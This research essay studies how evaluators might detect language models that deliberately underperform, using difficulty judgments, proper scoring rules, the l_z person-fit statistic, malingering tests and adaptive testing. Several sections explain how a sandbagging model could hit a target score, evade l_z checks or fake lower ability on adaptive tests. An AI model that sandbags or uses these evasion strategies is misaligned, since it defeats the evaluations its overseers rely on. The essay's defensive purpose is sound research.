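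The ratio depends heavily on the assumed spread. It would be 49 to 1 with a standard deviation of 10 points and 1.9 to 1 with 25 points. The bell curve also can't be quite right, since an average of 92 and a standard deviation of 20 would put a third of the estimates above 100%.

A beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 100%, avoids this problem but can reverse the conclusion. With the same averages and standard deviations, about 70% of the 10-cent group would give estimates of 99% or more. An estimate of 90% would then favor the solvers by about 2 to 1. The evaluator therefore has to measure the whole distribution of estimates in each group, not just the average.

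### Why opposite items work better than more of the same

Suppose the bell curves fit well enough, and half of the variance within each group comes from the habit *s*. Each group's variance is 20² = 400, so *s* and ε each contribute 200.

If the evaluator averages a judge's estimates for two similar traps, the variance from ε falls to 100. The variance from the judge's habit stays at 200, because the habit affects both estimates equally. The standard deviation of the average is therefore √300, or 17.3, and the groups' averages, still 30 points apart, now differ by 1.7 standard deviations.

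The evaluator could instead pair the trap with a bluff on which the groups differ by 30 points in the other direction. The estimates for the bluff are invented:

| | Weak judges | Able judges | Weak minus able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 92 | 62 | 30 |
| Bluff | 45 | 75 | −30 |
| Trap minus bluff | 47 | −13 | 60 |

Subtracting one estimate from the other removes *s*, because both contain it. The two ε terms have a combined variance of 400, so the standard deviation is again 20. The gap between the groups is now 60 points, or 3.0 standard deviations.

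The difference is easier to see as an error rate. Suppose the evaluator sorts judges into the two groups with a cutoff halfway between the averages:

| Estimates used | Gap in standard deviations | Judges in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| One trap | 1.5 | 23% |
| Average of two traps | 1.7 | 19% |
| Average of very many traps | 2.1 | 14% |
| One trap minus one bluff | 3.0 | 7% |

Adding traps can't reduce the error rate below 14%, because averaging never removes the habit.

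The calculation for the pair assumes that *s* is the same for both items and unrelated to ability, that the two ε terms are independent, and that a bluff can produce a 30-point gap. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Knowing the answer should make a bluff seem easier for others, but the students in Tullis and Feder's study raised their estimates by only four points as they learned the answers to trivia questions. With a four-point gap on the bluff, the pair would separate the groups by 34/20 = 1.7 standard deviations, no better than two traps.

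Subtracting the estimate for a matched partner without a trap, such as the banana-and-bagel problem, from the trap's estimate removes the habit but doesn't widen the gap. The result is a gap of 30 points with a standard deviation of 20, which is no better than the trap alone. Subtracting only half of the partner's estimate leaves some of the habit in but adds less noise, which raises the gap from 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations.

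If bluffs with 30-point gaps exist, the test would need few pairs. One pair would estimate a judge's ability with a standard error of 20/30 = 0.67, and eleven pairs would reduce it to 0.2. In the earlier example, 25 right-or-wrong answers to sharply discriminating items gave the same precision.

### Do models have such habits?

Some models seem to give generally higher difficulty ratings than others. Xiong and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the difficulty of the same exam questions from 0 to 100. On 201 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the average rating ranged from 17.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 54.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models also rated 158 questions from an exam for physician assistants, and the models' average ratings on the two exams correlated at 0.98.

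People seem less consistent. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that correlations in people's average confidence across different kinds of tasks were mostly between 0.21 and 0.39. But those tasks ranged from memory to visual perception, so they had much less in common than two medical exams.

The averages and standard deviations that Xiong and colleagues report imply that differences between models account for about 42% of the variance in ratings on each exam. The remaining variance includes real differences between questions, so models' share of the variance on a single question could be higher. It is therefore reasonable to assume that habit accounts for half of the variance, at least for these models.

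Some of that apparent habit may reflect ability. The three models with the highest average difficulty ratings were also the three oldest, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and MedGemma. Similarly, according to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, people's general confidence is distinct from their cognitive ability but tends to be higher in more able people. If able judges also tend to expect more success from others, traps alone are much less useful.

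Suppose able judges habitually add 20 points to all their estimates in the table of traps and bluffs. They now give 82% for the trap and 95% for the bluff. The gap on the trap shrinks from 30 points to 10, but the gap in the difference between the two estimates stays at 60 points.

A model's rating habit also depends on the prompt. When Xiong and colleagues added Claude's descriptions of what makes questions hard to the prompt, Llama's average rating fell by 16 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 11. Both items in a pair therefore need the same prompt.

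Subtracting one rating in a pair from the other doesn't correct for how widely each model spreads its ratings. On the licensing exam, the standard deviation of the ratings ranged from 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 21.5 for Llama 3.3, and Gemma 4 used only ten different values. A model whose ratings fall in a narrow range will show small differences within pairs even if it detects every trap. The evaluator could divide each difference by the standard deviation of that model's ratings on a set of ordinary items, using the same set for every model.

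Questionnaire researchers have long used the same equation. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so questionnaires often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I make friends easily" and "I prefer to be alone". In 2006, Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman proposed a model that gives each person a constant tendency like *s*. In simulations, *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* found that this model fitted the answers better than one without the tendency, but did not estimate people's true scores any better. One likely reason is that the questionnaires were balanced, so a tendency to agree largely canceled out. Simple subtraction may therefore be good enough for difficulty judgments too.

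Another way to remove the habit is to ask which of two items is harder. Xiong and colleagues tried this with seven open models. The best one chose correctly about 63% of the time, and swapping the order of the two questions changed the models' choices in 15% to 37% of cases. Evaluators should therefore ask for each comparison in both orders.

### Asking for the judgment

The evaluator should ask for the estimate in a separate session, before the model attempts the item. A model that has just answered may give an estimate that fits its answer.

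The model should not see the solution, although it did in the study by Li and colleagues. Seeing the solution to a trap would spoil the measurement, because a model that would have answered 10 cents would see that the answer is 5 cents and learn that the obvious answer is wrong.

An evaluator can stop a model from solving a short problem when it is only supposed to judge the difficulty by turning off hidden reasoning, as Barkan and colleagues did. Another way is to choose tasks too long to solve in one reply, such as repairing a large program, and limit how many tokens the model may use before it gives its estimate. The estimate is then a real forecast and uses far fewer tokens than an attempt.

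However, long tasks may weaken the signal. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem probably knew it was a trap because they had worked through it, and nobody has shown that a judge can recognize a trap in a task it has only read. In Kale's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not predict which mathematics problems it would solve until it had tried them. The evaluator should therefore test both short and long items.

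Repeating the question in fresh sessions and averaging the estimates reduces the random part of ε, but not the habit or any lasting quirk in how a particular model judges a particular item.

### Scoring rules that reward honest estimates

An evaluator can tell the model how its estimates will be scored. A scoring rule is proper if judges get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is one example.

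Suppose a judge believes that a randomly chosen student has a 70% chance of solving an item. If the judge reports 70%, the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the judge reports 90%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. A report of 50% also gives 0.25.

A judge who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The judge can change only the second term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*.

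Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the evaluator used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the rule would reward exaggeration, because the same judge would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

When the evaluator knows what share of students solved the item, the penalty can be the squared difference between the judge's estimate and that share. The judge then minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the average of the possible shares, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

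A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the judge is trying to score well. If the judge in the example reports 30% instead of 70%, the expected penalty rises by 0.16, but a model that prioritizes looking weak over scoring well will still misreport. Telling a model about the rule doesn't make it try to score well, and strategic misreporting remains possible under any rule.

When a model forecasts its own success, the Brier score can reward sandbagging. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of success expects a score of 0.21 if it forecasts honestly and tries its best. If it forecasts 0% and fails on purpose, it gets a perfect score of 0. An evaluator who trains or rewards a model for accurate forecasts should therefore have it forecast the success of others.

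### Calibrating the items and choosing among them

To estimate λ, the evaluator needs judgments from many models of known ability. The evaluator should measure that ability on a separate set of tasks, using good elicitation and models that have no known reason to hide what they can do. The evaluator then regresses the judgments of each item, or the differences within each pair, on ability.

Asking a language model which items will discriminate is unlikely to be a useful shortcut. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared models' predictions of ordinary item discrimination with measurements from people who took reading tests. Across 168 configurations, most correlations were near zero or negative. Many models seemed to rely on simple cues, such as passage length. No one has tested whether models can predict judgment discrimination,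 but there is little reason to expect them to do better.

The number of models limits how precisely the evaluator can estimate λ. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and judgments vary by 20 points around the regression line, the standard error of λ is about 20 divided by the square root of the number of models. That is 5.8 points with 12 models and 2 points with 100.

Suppose an evaluator tries 200 pairs on 12 models, and none of the pairs has any real judgment discrimination. About ten pairs will still appear to have a λ of more than 11 points in either direction.

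Even these figures are optimistic, because many models are closely related. Takayama and Shimizu point out that related models can violate the assumption that test-takers are independent. For example, ten versions of one open model might share a quirk that makes a useless item look excellent.

The evaluator should choose items using half of the models and estimate λ again using the other half, keeping each model family in a single half. In a similar test, the most discriminating safety prompts lost much of their apparent discrimination, and judgment items could too. The evaluator should drop any item whose λ changes sign in the second half, however well it did in the first.

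The evaluator then needs to test the chosen items on models released after the selection. Once every new model notices an item's trap, the item's λ falls to zero for those models. It could even change sign if the trap starts to seem obvious, which is a reason to include traps of different depths.

### Do the judgments add anything to the answers?

An item can have a large λ and still add nothing to a measurement of ability, because the models' answers may already contain the same information. To check, the evaluator predicts the ability of models not used in the calibration, first from their answers alone and then from their answers and judgments together.

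Suppose ability correlates at 0.9 with the score on the answers and at 0.6 with the judgments. The score alone explains 81% of the variance in ability. If the score and the judgments correlate at 0.67, adding the judgments explains no more of the variance. If they correlate at only 0.4, the two together explain 88%.

Overlap matters less when the evaluator is looking for hidden ability. If honest models' scores closely predict their judgments, a model whose judgments are much better than its score will stand out. If the two are only loosely related, many honest models will show the same mismatch. An item could therefore fail the check as a measure of ability but still help detect sandbagging.

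### Could fractional-response IRT fit the judgments?

Takayama and Shimizu's method, published in November 2026, looks like a natural way to analyze such data. It fits the two-parameter model to right and wrong answers and also to fractions between 0 and 1, which in their work are the probabilities that a model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. The method minimizes the same sum for both, −Σ[*Y* log *P* + (1 − *Y*) log(1 − *P*)], but lets the response *Y* be any fraction from 0 to 1. Only the model of the average response has to be correct, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between bell curves and beta distributions.

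The alternatives are more awkward because judges will sometimes estimate exactly 0% or 100%. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) notes that models based on the beta distribution can't handle those values without adjustments. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) handles them with a separate part of the model for scores at either end of the scale.

Fractions can also be much more informative than right and wrong answers. For 22 models with both kinds of data on MMLU, Takayama and Shimizu found that ability estimates had a typical standard error of 0.13 when based on probabilities and 0.50 when based on right and wrong answers. Difficulty judgments are a different kind of number, so they may not offer the same advantage. Takayama and Shimizu warn against substituting even a model's stated confidence for these probabilities without checking how the two relate.

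Raw difficulty judgments conflict with the method because it requires every item's discrimination to be positive or zero, so the evaluator would have to reverse the scale for traps. If an item worked in the opposite direction from the one expected, its estimated discrimination would be zero, and the evaluator might never notice the reversal. *β⁴-IRT* (2023) describes a related model that allows negative discrimination, but says that the model's parameters are hard to determine because different combinations can fit the same data.

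A judge's habit of rating everything as easy causes more trouble. The method gives each judge only one number, θ, so the habit would distort the estimate of ability. It would also make that estimate look too certain, because the standard errors assume that responses to different items are independent.

With the variances from the earlier example, the average of 20 similar traps has a standard error of √(200 + 200/20) = 14.5 points. Treating the traps as independent would understate it as √(400/20) = 4.5 points.

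Combining judgments with answers in a single fit would be even worse, because the method assumes both have the same expected value. But on the easier terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 80% success rate and solved 42%. A model's estimate of how many students will solve a task also needn't match its own success rate.

Most of these problems disappear if the evaluator fits the differences within pairs. Subtracting the trap's estimate from the bluff's removes the habit and gives a number between −100 and 100 points that should rise with ability, so the discrimination should be positive. Adding 100 and dividing by 200 turns this number into a fraction, which in the example would average 0.27 for weak judges and 0.57 for able judges.

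The two-parameter model would still give the curve the wrong shape. It predicts that the fraction approaches 1 as ability rises, which would mean the most able judges expect everyone to solve the bluff and nobody to solve the trap. Real estimates would level off well before that, or reverse if the trap came to seem obvious. For a first study, the linear equation is probably better, because a plot of the judgments against ability would quickly show where it fails.

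## Can a pattern of right and wrong answers show deliberate failure?

A test-taker who fails on purpose has to choose which items to get wrong, and those choices may not match the mistakes of someone who lacks the ability. Psychologists have long used such differences to identify people who feign memory loss or brain damage, often to win compensation or avoid prosecution. Some of their tests exploit misjudged difficulty, because someone feigning has to guess which tasks real patients can do and the examiner already knows.

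### Tasks that look harder than they are

In the Rey 15-item test, the examiner briefly shows a card with 15 symbols and asks the person to reproduce as many as possible. The task is easier than it sounds. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* (Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto, 2018) describes the card's five rows: 1 2 3, I II III, A B C, a b c, and a square, a triangle and a circle. The idea is that feigners will expect patients to remember only a few symbols, and so reproduce too few themselves. Examiners most often use a cut-off of nine.

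The test works less well than its rationale suggests. In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008) gave it to 33 patients with head injuries, mostly severe, and 123 healthy people, mostly students. Some of the healthy people did their best, and the others pretended to have a brain injury. One group of pretenders had no advice, a second knew the typical symptoms, and a third also had tips on avoiding detection, such as that a test that looks easy probably is easy, even for people with brain injuries.

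Everyone also took a forced-choice test with 100 trials. In each trial, they saw a simple drawing and then had to say which of two complex drawings contained it, even if they were guessing.

| Group | Rey symbols recalled (of 15) | Forced-choice answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, doing their best | 13.5 | 97.6 |
| Patients | 9.4 | 97.8 |
| Pretending, no advice | 9.6 | 88.1 |
| Pretending, knew the symptoms | 9.4 | 85.1 |
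| Pretending, knew the symptoms and had tips | 11.5 | 93.7 |

On the Rey test, the patients did no better than the pretenders without tips. Flagging everyone who recalled fewer than nine symbols would wrongly accuse 28% of the patients and catch only 37% of the pretenders without tips and 16% of those with tips. The forced-choice test worked better because patients found it as easy as healthy people did. Flagging scores below 95 would wrongly accuse 10% of the patients and catch 63% of the pretenders without tips, but only 42% of those with tips.

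The most useful items are therefore easy for anyone who tries but look hard to someone feigning failure, like the bluffs proposed for scoring difficulty judgments. Language models have probably read about these tests in their training data, so evaluators should expect them to behave more like the coached group.

### Scoring below chance

Forced-choice tests also allow a stricter criterion, a score well below chance. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option items will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3. A score of 14 is 2.5 standard deviations below that, and a guesser would score 14 or less only about once in 185 tests. It is more likely that the person recognized some right answers and avoided them. A person who knows 44 of the answers, avoids all of them and guesses on the other 56 items will score 14 on average.

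Liu, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients*, describe an early case from 1987. A 53-year-old woman was asked 100 times whether the examiner had just shown her a black pen or a yellow pencil, and she answered correctly 37 times. Someone guessing would score 37 or lower only 0.6% of the time.

Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that when people are asked to feign, about 40% deliberately choose wrong answers, while 45% to 50% mix right and wrong answers to stay near chance. In laboratory studies, checking for below-chance scores identifies 40% to 60% of feigners and correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases.

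Liu and colleagues' own test, which asks people to recognize designs, did much better. A cut-off of 18 out of 24 correctly identified 93% of feigning patients and 95% of genuine ones. But every feigning patient in the study had already scored below chance on a very similar test, so these figures probably overstate how well the new test would work on new cases.

Treating a below-chance score as a sign of deliberate failure assumes that people who don't know an answer pick each option equally often. Trap items violate this assumption. On a multiple-choice test of problems like the bat and ball, an honest but weak model could score close to zero by picking the tempting wrong answer every time. An evaluator who uses traps to collect difficulty judgments therefore needs other items to test for deliberate failure this way.

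### Which items people choose to fail

A feigner may score near chance overall but still be given away by which items they fail. Orthey and colleagues describe a study in which Frederick and Foster gave people 100 puzzles about abstract figures. People with real impairments could solve the easiest puzzles, while even healthy people could only guess at the hardest. When people answered honestly, their performance curve, which plots accuracy against difficulty, declined gradually. Feigners scored below chance on the easy puzzles and moved up towards chance on the hard ones. This makes sense because they could deliberately avoid a right answer only if they knew it, and they didn't know the answers to the hardest puzzles.

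Orthey and colleagues then tested whether apparent difficulty alone would produce a pattern. They analyzed data from 73 people who pretended to be red-green color-blind and said they had mixed right and wrong answers. In each of 100 trials, participants saw a red square and a green square and had to pick the green one. For about half of the participants, the researchers faded the squares by varying amounts. Fading makes no difference to someone who sees both colors as gray, but it makes some trials look harder.

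With ordinary squares, the total score barely distinguished the pretenders from simulated guessers (AUROC 0.53). With faded squares, the two groups could be distinguished better by how strongly their answers depended on the fading (AUROC 0.70). This dependence was statistically significant for 28% of the pretenders and 5% of the simulated guessers. Of those pretenders, three fifths did better on the vivid squares and the rest did better on the faded ones.

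The pattern in Liu and colleagues' test also differed from Frederick and Foster's. Feigning patients got 66% of the easy items and 31% of the hard ones right, compared with 98% and 90% for genuine patients. The feigners apparently expected genuine patients to fail the harder-looking items. An evaluator therefore needs to measure how far any pattern departs from an honest one, rather than look for one particular curve.

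### The person-fit statistic l_z

Person-fit statistics use the item parameters from item response theory to measure how improbable a test-taker's answers are, given their estimated ability. One of the most popular of these statistics is l_z, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, credits to Drasgow and colleagues (1985).

Let *X* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *P* be the probability of a right answer at the test-taker's ability. The log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

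*l* = Σ[*X* log *P* + (1 − *X*) log(1 − *P*)]

Replacing each *X* with its average, *P*, gives the expected value of *l*. Subtracting that from *l* leaves

Σ(*X* − *P*)*w*, where *w* = log(*P* / (1 − *P*))

The variance of each *X* is *P*(1 − *P*), and the model assumes that answers are independent once ability is fixed. The variance of the sum is therefore Σ*P*(1 − *P*)*w*². Dividing by its square root gives

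l_z = Σ(*X* − *P*)*w* / √(Σ*P*(1 − *P*)*w*²)

Suppose a model's chances of solving five items are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and it solves three. The table compares what each item adds to the top of the fraction if those are the three easiest or the three hardest:

| Chance of success | Weight *w* | Solves the three easiest | Solves the three hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
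| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |

The columns add up to about 1.0 and −6.2, and the denominator is 1.22 for both. The first pattern therefore has an l_z of +0.8 and the second −5.1, although both score 3 out of 5. The middle item adds nothing to either sum because neither a right nor a wrong answer would be surprising.

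In the two-parameter model, *w* equals *a*(θ − *b*), the item's discrimination times the gap between ability and difficulty. Errors in the estimated discriminations, which can be large for language models, therefore affect l_z.

Evaluators also have to estimate ability from the same answers. Fitting the estimate to those answers reduces the measured misfit, so l_z varies less than a standard bell curve. Sinharay explains that this happens even on long tests, and that cut-offs taken from the bell curve then flag too few people. Snijders's 2001 correction subtracts (Σ*P*′*w*)²/*I* from the variance, where *P*′ is the slope of the item's curve at that ability and *I* is the test's total Fisher information.

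The correction is zero in the five-item example because the easy and hard items balance. It matters when most items are easy for the test-taker, as they are for strong models on many benchmarks. On a long test with equal discriminations and equal numbers of items at success rates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the correction reduces the standard deviation by about a third. A pattern with a corrected value of −2 would then have an uncorrected l_z of only −1.35.

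A low l_z also doesn't prove intent. The version of Phi-3-mini that scored 92% on the order of adjectives and 22% on geometric shapes would fit a single ability scale badly, but nothing suggests it failed deliberately. A model that had memorized the answers to some hard questions would also fit badly.

### Testing person-fit on language models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who calibrated the eight safety benchmarks, also used l_z to look for sandbagging. They gave models 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, each preceded by an instruction saying that the model was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the extra caution applied to every request. In others it applied only to the category of harm where the model was usually weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They did about 30 runs for each kind of sandbagging.

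The researchers flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower. They chose this cut-off because it flagged 10% of 171 models that had no such instruction. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, the cut-off would have been −1.28.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 90% |
| Requests with the trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

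A model that is more cautious about everything looks much like an honest model that happens to be more cautious, so l_z has little to detect. The 35% averages over prompts with very different detection rates. Two wordings led to rates of 18% and 20%, while a third, which gave the model an incentive, led to 70%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added a second check, which compares a model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. Caution about every request shifted the ability estimate by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective kinds. This check alone caught 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging. But using both gives an honest model two chances to be flagged, and the second check needs an estimate from a time when the model was not sandbagging, which may not exist for a new model.

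If sandbagging is rare, most flags can be false even when a test catches most sandbaggers. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags, and a test flags 90% of sandbaggers and 10% of honest models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 sandbaggers and 990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to retest a model, but it doesn't establish that the model sandbagged.

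These detection rates may not carry over to capability tests. HarmBench scores a refusal as correct, so sandbagging here raised the models' scores, and the selective sandbaggers stood out by passing items they would normally fail. On a capability test, a sandbagger would stand out by failing items it should pass. The formula for l_z handles both cases, but the experiment covers only the first. The models were also following a simple prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a scheming model could vary its answers more cleverly and be harder to catch.

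### Small models that pick a letter

Below-chance scores can reveal deliberate failure only if the model identifies right answers and avoids them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small models do this when told to "deliberately underperform". Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, 500 in each subject. Guessing would give 10%. Every model scored above that in every subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

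Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform. Llama-3-8B scored lower, but largely because it favored certain letters, with E and F making up 58% of its answers. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy was 33 percentage points higher than without the instruction.

Small models can avoid right answers, despite the null result. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's fell to 3% in two subjects, though Llama's stayed above 10%. An instruction to "underperform" doesn't specify a method, so a model can comply by answering carelessly.

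Llama's preference for E might have come from the order of the options in the benchmark. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options so that every answer moved to a different letter. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after. With the rotated options, it scored 72% when the right answer was E and 4% when it was A. But Llama did not follow a fixed rule, since it kept the same letter on only 37% of individual questions, below the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as evidence that the model was tracking letters.

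An evaluator can measure such a preference with normalized entropy, −Σ*p* log *p* / log 10, where *p* is the share of answers given to each of the ten letters. It is 1 when a model uses all ten letters equally, 0.30 when it splits its answers evenly between two, and 0 when it always uses one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 when it answered honestly to 0.68 when it was told to underperform. The check takes almost no effort and needs no access to the model's internals. However, Cacioli notes that the false-positive rate is unknown, and that a more sophisticated model could choose wrong answers by their content and show no preference for particular letters.

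More precise instructions didn't always make the models sandbag more skillfully. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) gave two Llama models with 8 billion parameters six instructions to do badly. One told them to work out the most likely answer and then choose another. Given that instruction, Llama-3-8B chose option I 99.9% of the time, the same option it chose when it saw the answer format but no question.

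With the ordinary sandbagging instruction, one model gave the same letter for 50% of its answers and the other did so for 64%. Both were still more likely to be right on questions they had answered correctly when honest. Answers that heavily favor one letter can therefore contain evidence of which questions a model can answer, and an evaluator shouldn't discard them for that reason alone.

### Why an overconfident model misses its target

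An overconfident model that aims for a particular score tends to fall short, because some of its honest answers turn out wrong. In the earlier example, a model aiming for 50 scored about 33. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes two ways a model could choose which questions to fail. In both, the model estimates its chance of success on each question and deliberately fails enough of them to lower its predicted score to the target.

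If the model is given one question at a time, it honestly attempts each with a probability equal to the target score divided by its forecast chance of success. To score 25%, it would honestly attempt half of the questions on which it forecasts a 50% chance. If it is given the whole test at once, it honestly attempts the questions with the highest forecasts until those forecasts add up to the target number of correct answers, and deliberately fails the rest.

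Suppose a test has 40 easier questions, on which a model forecasts a 95% chance of success and really has an 80% chance, and 60 harder ones, on which it forecasts 75% and really has 30%. It expects to score 83 if it tries its best, but would score 50. It wants to score 25. The table shows its average score with these forecasts and with two improved versions:

| Forecasts for easier and harder questions | Sees one question at a time | Sees the whole test |
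|---|---|---|
| 95% and 75% (overconfident) | 14 | 21 |
| 57% and 45% (right on average) | 24 | 33 |
| 80% and 30% (right for each group) | 25 | 25 |

With the overconfident forecasts, the model misses its target by 11 points if it receives one question at a time, but by only 4 points if it receives the whole test. Random variation could easily hide a 4-point gap. Even a score of 14 is suspicious only if the evaluator has reason to expect a higher one.

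Barkan and colleagues used forecasts that models had made for Python tasks to calculate how both strategies would perform. No model was actually sandbagging. The target was GPT-4.1's score, and a model would set off an alarm if it scored below Llama Scout, the weakest model tested. Every model would have set it off with either strategy. When the target was instead 70% of a model's own true score, newer and more capable Claude models seemed to come closer to it, while the GPT and Llama families showed no trend.

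The clue disappears if a model can solve every question, because it then can't be overconfident. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend including extremely difficult questions in tests with regulatory thresholds. They cite an experiment by van der Weij and colleagues in which models hit a target score fairly accurately when they could have answered every question correctly.

Better self-knowledge also removes the clue, and a small improvement may be enough. The second row of the table uses the model's original forecasts, multiplied by 0.6 so that their average is correct. The model is no better at predicting which questions it can solve, but it scores within about a point of its target when given one question at a time. When given the whole test, it scores above the target, which is less likely to set off an alarm for low scores. A model could learn roughly how much to correct from published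 research on overconfidence, which Barkan and colleagues expect future training data to include.

A model can hit its target score and still give an implausible pattern of answers. If the model in the example forecasts accurately and sees one question at a time, it gets 25% of both the easier and the harder questions right. If all the questions have a discrimination of 1, an honest model with the same score would get about 49% of the easier ones and 9% of the harder ones right. The sandbagger's l_z would average about −4, far below the cut-off of −0.87 in the HarmBench experiment.

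If the model is given the whole test at once, its pattern of answers is too neat instead. It gets 25 of the 40 easier questions right and none of the 60 harder ones, which gives an l_z of about +2.4. A check that flags only low values would miss this, so evaluators should also check for unusually high values. But a model that got 49% of the easier questions and 9% of the harder ones right would hit its target and have an ordinary l_z. To do that, it would have to predict how hard each question is for a weaker model.

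## Does adaptive testing help when a model may be failing on purpose?

On a fixed test, a model that fails on purpose has to give a believable mix of answers to easy, medium and hard items. This is easier on an adaptive test, which chooses each item based on the answers so far. The test therefore skips most items that are far too easy or too hard for the ability the model displays, which are the items most likely to expose it.

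### How an adaptive test works

In a computerized adaptive test, the computer chooses each item so that its difficulty matches the current estimate of ability, then uses the answer to update the estimate (Wise and Kingsbury, 2000, *Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program*). The test stops after a set number of items or once the estimate is precise enough.

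Suppose an evaluator has items with a discrimination of 2 at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, and assumes at the start that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After each answer, the most probable ability is the θ that satisfies

θ = Σ*a*(*X* − *P*)

where *X* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *P* is the chance of a right answer at that θ. The first item has a difficulty of 0, and the model gets it right. The new estimate is 0.52, because *P* is then 0.74 and 2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.52. The next item is the one with the difficulty closest to 0.52.

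| Item's difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Right | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | Right | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The standard error is again 1 divided by the square root of the total Fisher information, including 1 for the starting assumption. Each perfectly matched item adds 1, so the evaluator would need at least 11 items to reach a standard error of 0.3.

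### What the method gains with honest models

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tested this kind of selection on six language models, using versions saved at many points during their training. With ten items per benchmark, the adaptive method misjudged a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier selection method. It also showed much smoother progress from one saved version to the next.

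The adaptive method's ranking advantage shrank to almost nothing against the strongest competing method, which used 143 items (8.6 places against 8.7), but the adaptive curves were still about a third as jagged. Scoring with item response theory made the rankings more accurate, and adaptive selection smoothed the curves. An evaluator who distrusts a model could therefore keep the item response theory scoring but give every model the same items.

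*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used results from more than 3,000 models. Its system, ATLAS, picks each item at random from the five most informative and stops once the standard error reaches a set level, after between 30 and 500 items. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, ATLAS needed 41 of 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, on a scale from about −3 to 3.

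The gains were smaller on the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed. On three of them, about ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score across all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

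Random selection probably catches up because the goal was to predict the score on the whole benchmark. A random sample includes very easy and very hard items in their true proportions, while an adaptive test avoids them.

### A precise measurement of a pretended ability

No published experiment seems to have used an adaptive test on a language model that fails on purpose, so the argument here is based on the formulas.

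If the model in the example gives the opposite answers (wrong, right, wrong, wrong), it gets items with difficulties of 0, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.4. The estimate ends at −0.64 instead of 0.64, but the standard error is still 0.48. The calculation does not account for whether the model could have answered correctly, and the test never gives it an item harder than 0.

Suppose a model with an ability of 2 answers as a model with an ability of −1 would. The test soon settles on items with a difficulty near −1. The model could solve 99.8% of these, but it fails half of them. After about a dozen items, the standard error falls to 0.3 and the test stops with an estimate of about −1, ten standard errors below the model's true ability. Stopping at a set precision even helps the model hide its ability, because a success rate near 50% gives the most information and so ends the test soonest.

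A model can fake lower ability simply by solving every item that seems easier than some level and failing every item that seems harder. If it judged difficulty perfectly, its answers would be suspiciously neat, but its misjudgments make them look more natural.

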